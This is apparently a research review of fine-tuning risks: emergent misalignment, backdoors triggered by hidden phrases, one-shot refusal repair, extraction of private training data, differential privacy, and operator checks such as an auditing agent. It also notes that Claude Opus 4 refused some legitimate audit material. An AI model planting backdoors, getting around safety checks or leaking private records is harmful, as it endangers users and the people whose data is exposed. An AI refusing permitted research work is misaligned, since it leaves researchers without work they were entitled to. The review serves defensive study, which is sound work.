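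The largest replication found emergent misalignment in only some models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment. They tested the models by having them complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Asked to continue a sentence about being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of two runs, and three more did so in one.

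Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the problem comes from training for too long and can be avoided. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. To know when to stop, the trainer needs a test for misalignment and copies of the model saved at several points in the run. The researchers could not get usable copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight change) instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

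However, insecure code seems to trigger misalignment only weakly in smaller models, and the apparent size threshold doesn't hold for other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 41 per cent. Companies are more likely to train on financial or medical advice than on deliberately flawed code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own tests with medical data, early stopping worked in only two thirds of cases.

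Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing dangerous code, can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, and there are two competing explanations for this. The first is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who keeps supplying dangerous code is probably malicious, so the model shifts towards writing as a malicious person would on every subject. The second is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too.

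The persona study tested both accounts on Qwen2.5-14B. It identified a set of internal directions, already present before fine-tuning, that represent the kind of character the model is writing as. Removing those directions from the model's activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45 per cent. Removing them from the gradient instead made almost no difference, which counts against the by-product account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign that the pattern exists beforehand, which is that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

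That is good evidence about one model, but it doesn't settle the dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) argues that the explanations can't be tested against each other because each rests on a different combination of data, models and training set-ups. A single misalignment rate also hides differences in how the models misbehave. Those trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things.

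### Attacks and defences under the same conditions

Most researchers in this field test their own methods on models they choose. Li and colleagues repeated a range of published attacks and defences on the same small models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, and many results changed. Several of the attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains a hidden trigger. In earlier work on larger models, a backdoor planted in one language had worked in others more than 90 per cent of the time, but it failed in all 24 of Li and colleagues' cross-language tests. The overtraining attack was about as effective on the 3-billion-weight Llama as its inventors had reported for an 8-billion-weight one.

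The survey sorts defences by phase. A developer can harden the base model before fine-tuning, the trainer can restrict how the weights change during it, and someone can try to find and remove the damage afterwards. Protection was often partial, even against attacks from the same phase. SaLoRA, which steers weight changes away from safety-related directions, kept the refusal rate at 99 per cent when the training data was ordinary. With 250 harmful examples among 5,000, the rate was 16 per cent for Llama and 12 per cent for Qwen, compared with 4 and 6 per cent without SaLoRA.

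Across phases, the results were usually worse:

- Antidote, which deletes suspect weights after training, reduced the success of a backdoor planted during training from 84 to 44 per cent on a safety-trained Llama. On the same model without safety training, success rose from 64 to 98 per cent, and harmful answers without the trigger rose from 4 to 88.
- Safe LoRA, which moves an adapter back towards the safety-trained model, helped on four of five models against that backdoor. Against a backdoor hidden in a shared adapter, it lowered success by four points at most.
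- Three methods of hardening the base model made almost no difference to a later backdoor in the layer that turns words into numbers. The triggers still worked at least 98 per cent of the time.

The last result arose partly because the hardening methods aim to preserve refusals or remove harmful knowledge, whereas that backdoor made the model mislabel film reviews. The tests of harmful requests were also small, often only 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The large reversals are harder to dismiss, and they show that a defence's published success rate is a poor guide to how well it will work on a model or against an attack it hasn't been tested on.

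### Repair after training

Refusals that are easily removed may also be easy to restore. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues claim that training on a single example can restore them. They collected 256 harmful requests, generated a refusal to each with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and used an optimisation procedure to choose the refusal that best restored safety without harming the skill the model had gained from fine-tuning. The chosen example was a refusal to explain how to get past security checks. They then trained the damaged model on it ten times, which took a minute or two.

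After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.5 per cent of harmful requests, and after the repair it answered none. The rate fell from 98.5 to 16.4 per cent for Mistral and from 98.8 to 10.0 per cent for Qwen. The models' performance on the tasks they had learned changed by no more than half a point. A single refusal example was enough for the repair even after training on 1,000 harmful examples.

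Their explanation starts from the gradient that a refusal produces. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ. The share of the gradient that the k strongest patterns account for is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

In the four open-weight models, the 20 strongest of several thousand patterns made up between 86 and 95 per cent of the total. The main patterns from one general refusal also overlapped heavily with those from the whole set. Different refusals therefore push the weights in nearly the same few directions, so one example can replace many. Guo and colleagues provide independent support, finding that ten refusals brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000.

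The claim of full recovery has limits, some of which appear in the study's own results. Full recovery means that a model is as safe as it was before fine-tuning, so the repaired Mistral still answers one harmful request in six. The result also depends on which example is used for the repair. Llama-2-7B-Chat still answered 16 per cent of harmful requests after a repair with a refusal about malware, but almost none after repairs with general refusals. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many. When the researchers added the safety directions directly to the weights, too strong a correction made the model refuse harmless requests.

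Backdoors are the clearest reason to doubt that repairs work. Zhang and colleagues removed one from Llama-3.1-8B, cutting harmful answers to triggered requests from 93 per cent to zero. Li and colleagues used 50 refusals to repair two safety-trained models with a different backdoor, and got opposite results. The trigger's success rate fell from 56 to 6 per cent on Qwen but rose from 82 to 88 per cent on Llama. Without the trigger, both models refused every harmful request before and after the repair, so someone who didn't know the trigger could not have told which repair had worked.

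Restored refusals also don't show that a model is free of emergent misalignment, because the one-shot study measured only harmful requests and task performance. Emergent misalignment may be harder to undo than lost refusals. In the experiment with risky financial advice, pushing Llama-3.3-70B's activations towards honesty still left between 21 and 24 per cent of answers misaligned, down from 41 per cent.

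Repairing a model's safety training takes little enough compute that an operator can do it after every fine-tuning job, and a company can do it on its own models. It doesn't stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals, because they can skip the repair or fine-tune the model again afterwards.

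## How much of its training data can be recovered from a fine-tuned model?

How much an attacker can recover depends mostly on how often the data appeared in training and how much the attacker already knows. In one recent experiment, a small model produced 95 per cent of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 20 times in its fine-tuning data, but very few of those that appeared once. Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat text from its original training, including long passages of copyrighted books.

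Fine-tuning data is more exposed than pretraining data because there is less of it and training repeats it more often. In pretraining, a model sees a vast number of documents, usually only a few times each. The support company in the earlier example trains three times on just 5,000 messages, so each message influences the weights much more. Fine-tuning data also more often includes personal text such as customer complaints, medical letters or private messages.

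### Two kinds of attack

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and calculates a score for it from the model's output. If the score is above some threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. This can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on letters about HIV patients, finding that someone's letter was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

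In extraction, the attacker doesn't have the secret and gets the model to generate it, for instance by entering the start of a letter and letting the model continue until it produces the phone number. Both attacks use the finished model, whereas other attacks recover data from the gradients that devices share during training.

Researchers usually report the true-positive rate of a membership test (the share of training records it flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of other records it flags by mistake). In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) reached a true-positive rate of 66 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the best earlier method. They tested GPT-2, a small older model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. If an attacker had 10,000 records,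 of which 100 were in the training data, this test would flag 66 of the 100 but also 99 of the other 9,900, so most of the flagged records would not be training data. With a stricter threshold, it would flag 14 training records and about 10 others.

Their attack compares the fine-tuned model with its base model on the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to guess. It adds up how much fine-tuning raised the log-probabilities of the correct tokens (P) and how much it lowered them (N), then uses P/N to score whether the text was in the training data. Tokens that the model guesses correctly are less informative because training gives them a smaller push. Only text in the training data gets this direct push, which is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token at 0.05 gets 19 times the push of one at 0.95.

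The attacker needs the base model and the probabilities that the tuned model assigns to each token. Anyone who downloads an adapter for an open-weight model can get both, while a chatbot that returns only text provides neither. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that several existing attacks worked better when they compared the tuned model with the public base model.

A single pass over the training data is enough to expose much of it. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, their test identified 54 per cent of training records after one pass and 90 per cent after three, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

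### Recovering planted secrets and real names

To measure extraction, researchers often plant test strings, called canaries, in the training data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 other examples. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times, along with the text that preceded it in its original record. They trained four small models with LoRA for three passes over the data, then prompted the models with the preceding text and counted a success if the right address or number appeared in the output.

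Llama-3.2-1B produced 16 per cent of the canaries that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. Google's Gemma-2-2B produced 88 per cent at ten copies, while the newer Gemma-3-1B produced only 8 per cent at twenty and 62 per cent at fifty. To check that the increases with repetition weren't due to some canaries being easier to learn, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 strings at different numbers of copies. It produced none of them when trained on one copy of each, 90 per cent with ten copies and 98 per cent with fifty.

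This set-up favoured the attacker, because nearly half of the other examples taught the models to find personal details in a text and repeat them. Real hospital records gave a very different result. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B on 26,306 German discharge summaries. Training runs in the study lasted 10 to 25 passes. The names were in the text the model read, not in the follow-up plans it learned to write. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the tuned model completed the name correctly about once per run, no more often than the base model, which had never seen the records.

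The researchers also counted every output that matched any name in the records. In one run they found 1,940 matches before fine-tuning and 1,604 after it, presumably because common German names turn up by chance, but the number of different names rose from 719 to 1,334. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Repetition probably matters more when the secret is part of the answer the model learns to write, as it was in the canary experiment.

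Membership tests are a poor substitute for trying to extract the data. Noor and colleagues used one such test to predict which canaries the models would produce, and it did little better than guessing. Extraction can also work on models that don't write from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports attacks on LLaDA-8B, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. After five training passes over emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, the share of the attacks' guesses that were right (their precision) rose from near zero to between 18 and 35 per cent.

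### Does LoRA leak less?

LoRA usually leaks less training data than full fine-tuning, but a well-informed attacker can still recover a lot of it. Ilić and colleagues trained the same models on the same news articles with both methods, and their membership test identified far fewer of the articles as training data after LoRA. The table shows the share it identified at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

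| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA's advantage shrinks as the models grow. The tests also covered only rank 16, and a larger adapter may store more. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increases with rank and then levels off.

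Some of LoRA's advantage could come from learning the task less well. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by comparing models with similar losses on text they hadn't trained on. It measured attacks by AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random one from outside the training data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data unlike the pretraining data, an attacker who had only the base model for comparison averaged 0.96 against full fine-tuning and 0.66 against LoRA. An attacker who could train a comparison model on similar records reached 1.00 and 0.93. On data that resembled the pretraining data, this stronger attacker reached 1.00 against both.

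Extraction results also depend on what the attacker knows. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 models for ten passes on scientific papers, then generated text from an almost empty prompt. With 20 copies of each paper in the training data, more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's output paraphrased a training paper, while LoRA models copied almost nothing. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA with 20 copies, but gave Llama the exact text before each secret and recovered 95 per cent of the secrets. LoRA therefore makes a model less likely to repeat its training data unprompted, but gives little protection against an attacker who already has most of a record and is trying to extract the rest.

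### Leaks from the original training

Fine-tuning can also expose data the customer never supplied. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on the names and email addresses of ten people from Enron. The tuned model gave the correct address for 69.9 per cent of the other people they asked about. Prompts designed to get around the original model's refusals recovered no addresses.

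Much of that may be guesswork, since ten examples are enough to show that John Smith's address is probably john.smith@enron.com. When the researchers checked this on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning recovered 35 per cent of all the addresses but only 3.7 per cent of those outside Enron's domain. The lower figure was still about 20 times the rate before fine-tuning.

A later experiment gives better evidence that fine-tuning brings back information a model has already learned. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of names and had it generate possible email addresses for each. They then trained an adapter on the pairs to which the model assigned the highest probability, using no genuine private records as training data. Across six models, this raised the share of correct addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one test, an adapter raised recovery from 42 to 63 per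 cent on a model that had earlier learned the addresses, but gave no gain on a matched model that hadn't. The method worked poorly for random pairings of names and addresses, so it seems to depend on some pattern in the pairings.

A similar effect occurs with books, which are much longer texts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, and measured how much of each book the models reproduced in word-for-word matches of at least five words, over 100 attempts per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7 per cent of the average book, and no match was longer than 26 words. After training only on Haruki Murakami's books, the three models reproduced an average of 49 per cent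 of books by other authors, and the longest matches exceeded 460 words.

That average overstates the copying. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, although unrelated books scored far lower in control tests. Copied passages of 50 words or more made up only about 3 per cent of an average book. The share was much higher for popular books, and GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of that length.

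The text came from the models' original training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami, while computer-generated stories had very little. Tests of Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released both before and after instruction training, also pointed to the original training as the source. The earlier version reproduced up to 92 per cent of a test book and the later one between 10 and 25 per cent, but fine-tuning raised the later version's share to between 50 and 80 per cent. Instruction training had made the model repeat less of the books without removing them from its weights. Similarly, a fine-tuned model can lose its refusals and still retain some of the knowledge behind them.

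LoRA doesn't prevent this kind of leak, which still occurred when the researchers used LoRA to train DeepSeek-V3.1 on Tinker. A novelist who fine-tunes a writing assistant on their own books could unknowingly publish someone else's sentences.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

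Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small probability that the limit fails. S could be all the models for which an attacker's membership test gives a positive result. Suppose that happens for 1 per cent of models trained without a certain patient's record. If δ is small enough to ignore, the inequality limits how often the test can be positive for models trained with the record:

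| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The last two limits come from applying the inequality to negative results as well. At ε = 1 the test is almost useless to an attacker, while at ε = 5 the guarantee would allow a nearly perfect test. Any protection beyond the guarantee has to be shown by experiment.

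The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes how each batch of examples updates the weights:

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each example.
2. It shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. If C is 1 and the gradient has length 4, it divides every number in the gradient by 4.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C to every number in the total, and updates the weights. Since no example can contribute more than C, the noise hides whether any one of them was in the batch.
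4. It keeps track of the total privacy loss over all the updates. The trainer chooses the amount of noise so that this total stays within the chosen ε.

Limiting the gradients without adding noise does not reliably prevent extraction. In the canary experiment, it cut Llama's extraction rate at ten copies from 64 per cent to almost zero, but at fifty copies Llama produced every canary. It also raised Gemma-3-1B's rate at fifty copies from 62 to 83 per cent. When Noor and colleagues added enough noise to reach ε = 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models.

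That result is better than the formal guarantee, which applied to single records in this experiment. If one person has k records, the ε for that person is about k times as large. For a phone number that appears in 50 records, an ε of 5 becomes about 250, which guarantees practically nothing.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of what to protect, called the privacy unit, as essential to understanding any such guarantee. To protect a person, the trainer has to know which records belong to them and limit the combined influence of those records, for example by capping how many each person contributes. The German hospital data didn't group records by patient, which limited how well the researchers could study protection for each person.

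### What privacy costs in accuracy

Private training made all four models in the canary experiment less accurate. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with private training at ε = 5 on two tasks: sorting news articles into four topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private |
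|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma, which did no better than guessing on the sentence pairs, is a Google model pretrained with differential privacy. According to Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling*, it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its private pretraining doesn't protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, it produced 46 per cent of the canaries that appeared 50 times.

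Better settings might reduce these losses. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for private and ordinary training, but Szep and colleagues say that private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more time. In repeated runs on the hospital records, private training lowered the average task score only from 0.719 to 0.701 and cut the number of matching names from 1,562 to 327. It was less effective for an 8-billion-weight model, which completed 13 names exactly after private training and 8 after ordinary training.

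Researchers disagree about how small ε needs to be. Noor and colleagues found that a membership test did no better than guessing at ε = 3, 5 or 8. Marek and colleagues, whose attacker could train a comparison model on similar data, still reached average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.71 against LoRA at ε = 8, and they recommend values below 0.1. But some of their scores look too high. At ε = 0.1 the guarantee limits the average AUC to about 0.55, yet they report 0.75 for full fine-tuning on data resembling the pretraining data. Something other than the influence of individual records must have raised that score, possibly their choice to report the best of several attack settings.

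Private training also requires control over the training code. An organisation has that control when it trains on its own machines, but Marek and colleagues note that the fine-tuning services for closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't offer private training.

### Cleaning or replacing the data

Removing duplicates is the cheapest protection and can be very effective against extraction. For Gemma-2-2B, cutting the copies of a secret from ten to one reduced extraction from 90 per cent to zero. But software that removes only identical documents will miss a phone number that appears in ten different letters. Removing duplicates also doesn't prevent membership inference, which can detect records that appear only once.

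Removing names, addresses and other identifiers from the training data prevents the model from repeating them, provided the software finds them all. Names are especially hard to find because, unlike phone numbers, they have no fixed format. The remaining text can also identify a person. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy. Someone could also identify a patient with a rare illness in a small town by comparing the record with a local news story.

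Training on synthetic data avoids using the real records directly, but Ponomareva and colleagues warn against assuming that such data is private. A model that has learned from real records can generate near-copies of them. If that model was trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers everything it generates, and the organisation can use the synthetic records for ordinary fine-tuning on any service. The synthetic records will still be less accurate than the originals, so the loss of accuracy from protecting privacy occurs before fine-tuning instead of during it.

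An organisation can also train a finished model to withhold personal details. Szep and colleagues showed an 8-billion-weight model pairs of texts with and without personal details and trained it to prefer the versions without them. The number of matching names fell from 5,469 to 18, and the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. This method reduced the matches much more than private training did on the same model, but it has no mathematical guarantee. The names may still be in the weights, as the books were in Llama-3.1-405B, and later fine-tuning could bring them back.

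## What can the operator of a hosted service check, and how well does it work?

The operator of a hosted service can check the customer, the training data, the finished model and every request the model receives. It can also change the training so that harmful examples have less effect. None of these measures is reliable on its own. In a 2025 test on eight kinds of attack, an automated auditor detected 56 per cent of the harmful fine-tuning jobs and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of its audits of harmless ones. Once a customer has downloaded a model's weights, the operator can no longer monitor that copy or switch it off.

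### The customer and the data

When the support company asks to train a model on its 5,000 messages, the operator first sees an account, a payment method and perhaps past activity on the service. OpenAI requires the customer to name a base model, a training file and a training method, but not to explain what the model is for. An operator can reduce the risk by admitting only customers it already knows. OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closed to new customers, which has this effect. However, this also keeps out honest newcomers, and an established customer can still upload harmful data.

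The operator can next check the training data. Microsoft's service, as the company described it in 2025, screens a dataset during import and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a list of the categories involved and pays nothing. However, the check can block a legitimate project. In a question on a Microsoft forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a classifier that needed violent examples in its training data. Microsoft had already let the organisation change the content filters on its deployed models, but the training check still rejected the data because of 70 violent lines. The support company could have the same problem if enough of its angry customers write threats.

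Customers can't always tell why a file has failed a check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 mini as unsafe. The customer said the same file had worked with GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's public moderation model, a filter that scores text for harmful content, had flagged none of it at a very strict threshold. Posts like this show that unexplained rejections happen, but not how often, and the customer may have been wrong about the file.

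There is firmer evidence that the public filter both flags harmless data and misses attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that the filter flagged 10.75 per cent of HelpSteer, a public collection of questions and answers. One flagged passage was a reflection on why people fear death. The researchers then built a dataset from HelpSteer in which 1 per cent of the examples came from an attack, and the filter flagged none of those. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, shows that judging examples one at a time cannot catch every harmful dataset.

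### Changing the training

The operator runs the training program, so it can change the loss to limit what the model learns from harmful examples that get past the filter.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, begin before any customer arrives. They train the base model to refuse harmful requests and, at the same time, to keep this quantity small:

sharpness = L(θ) − min L(φ), over all φ within distance ρ of θ

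Here θ is the model's current weights and L is its loss on a set of harmful answers. Sharpness is the largest drop in that loss that a small change to the weights could cause. When sharpness is close to zero, harmful examples produce only small gradients at the start of fine-tuning. The researchers also simulate a step of harmful training and train the model to keep refusing after it.

During the customer's job, Antibody gives each example a score:

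r = log [p(customer's answer) / p(standard refusal)]

Each p is the probability that the model currently gives to that reply. A safety-trained model usually finds a refusal more probable than a harmful answer, so harmful examples tend to score low. The scores then determine how much each example i counts within its batch:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

If a batch contains two support replies that each score 2 and a harmful answer that scores −3, each of the three would count for a third of the update in ordinary training. With Antibody, each support reply counts for 49.8 per cent and the harmful answer for 0.3 per cent.

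The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, with customer datasets in which one example in five was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the tuned models answered harmfully, and their scores on the customer's task.

| Customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
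| Judging film reviews | 36.3 | 1.5 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Sorting news by topic | 34.6 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| School maths | 23.9 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| General instructions | 39.5 | 24.2 | 61.4 | 58.1 |

Antibody almost eliminated harmful answers on the three narrow tasks but not on general instructions. An older method called Lisa, which alternates the customer's data with safety examples, left only 11.4 per cent of answers harmful on general instructions. The result for general instructions comes from a single run, but that task is the closest of the four to training a general assistant.

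For honest customers, the main drawback of Antibody is that fine-tuning takes longer. A customer's job took 28 minutes instead of 16. Preparing the base model took almost six hours instead of one, but the operator does that only once. On maths data with no harmful examples, Antibody raised accuracy from 12.2 to 15.8 per cent.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, leave the base model as it is and add a penalty during the customer's job. The penalty concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, even if it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. For each head h, Surgery measures the average attention that the sink receives, a, and compares harmful answers with refusals:

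dₕ = aₕ(harmful answers) − aₕ(refusals)

In one set of runs, the number of heads with a positive d rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the training data went from zero to a half. That is a small change and only a correlation. The researchers also report that switching off such heads reduced harmful answers, although one sentence of their paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake. Surgery discourages positive values by training on

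loss = loss on customer's data + λ × average of max(0, dₕ)

The penalty depends on the model's internal activity rather than its answers. The operator supplies the harmful answers and refusals needed to calculate it.

The Surgery method cut Llama-3-8B's harmful answers from 27.6 to 8.9 per cent and raised its maths accuracy from 64.7 to 68.5 per cent when a tenth of the 1,000 maths training examples were harmful. With no harmful examples, it cut harmful answers from 15.1 to 5.5 per cent, so it also limits accidental damage. It lengthened the job from 11 minutes to about 14.

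Surgery's results depend heavily on the training settings. At ten times the learning rate, the model trained with Surgery gave 23.3 per cent harmful answers and could barely do the maths, though ordinary training at that rate also ruined it. Raising λ from 300 to 500 increased a Qwen model's harmful answers from 11.3 to 22.2 per cent. An operator would therefore have to choose λ separately for each base model and limit the learning rate, which OpenAI lets customers adjust.

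Both studies used harmful examples written in plain language, so they don't show whether the methods work on disguised data. Li and colleagues compared defences and found that many did much worse outside the conditions of their original tests, which is a reason for caution.

### When the customer writes the training loop

Both methods assume that the operator decides how the training works. Nguyen and colleagues give the operator "full control over the fine-tuning process", and Liu and colleagues also assume that the operator hosts the finished model.

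On a service such as Tinker, the operator still computes the updates, so it could add a penalty or change how much each example counts, but the customer chooses the batches, the loss function and the learning rate. Antibody weights each example by comparing it with the others in its batch, so an example alone in its batch always gets a weight of 1. An unannounced penalty would also interfere with legitimate work, since people who write their own training loop usually want to know exactly what each update does.

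The operator could instead offer only base models that it has already hardened. The hardening would still affect a training loop written by the customer, but if the model is open-weight, the customer can download the original and train it elsewhere. Neither study tested its method on a service of this kind, so there is little reason yet to rely on training-time protection there.

### Testing the finished model

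After training, the operator can test the tuned model before the customer uses it. Microsoft evaluates the model for harmful responses, and OpenAI also runs safety tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset of questions about data, paired with plans for analysing it, had passed these tests earlier but now failed them with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the fault was in the tests.

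A failed test can point to a real problem even when the customer is honest, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The support company would want to know that before its own customers use the model.

A fixed set of harmful requests can also miss a model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances. Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and had six tools. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model, question the base and tuned models side by side, run Python code, and put 330 standard harmful requests to either model. The sixth tool adapted those requests to patterns the agent had found in the training data. In one example, the tuned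 model gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of the standard requests, but to 57 per cent once the agent added a phrase from the data.

At the end, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's service: eight using published attacks, which basic moderation doesn't catch, and five using harmless datasets. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows the percentage of audits of attack models that detected the attack, at three false-alarm rates.

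| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus adapted requests | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten audits, then a reviewing agent, with training data and both models | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

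The standard requests alone were poor at detecting attacks, which is a problem for any operator that uses only these requests as its final test. With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, and it did worst on a dataset that showed no sign of its purpose. It could often also explain the attack it detected.

The 56.2 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Each set of tools was tested on only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. Even if those audits had been independent, the true rate could be about 5 per cent, and they were not independent because they covered only five models. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that one false alarm, the auditor with all its tools would detect only 6.2 per cent. Combining ten audits gave a much steadier result, with 49.4 per cent detected and no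 false alarms.

False alarms matter because most customers are presumably honest. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, the auditor with all its tools would catch about 6 of the 10 harmful jobs in every 10,000 and also flag about 100 harmless ones. A small team could review that many by hand, but automatic rejection would turn away far more honest customers than dishonest ones.

The agent had grounds for some of the high scores it gave harmless datasets. The model tuned for Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Training on Alpaca had weakened refusals. The agent also gave a high score to a model trained on protein data because it classified the data as false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a capable auditor can sometimes get harmful answers out of a harmless model, which makes it hard to decide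 what should count as a false alarm.

A simple audit using the training data and both models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. For the $3.30 support job on Tinker, the same audit would add almost a third to the price, and a combined audit would cost several times as much as the training. A newer model might detect more, but the most capable model isn't always usable. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's stronger model at the time, made it refuse to work with some of the material, so the researchers chose Sonnet.

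### Monitoring the model in use

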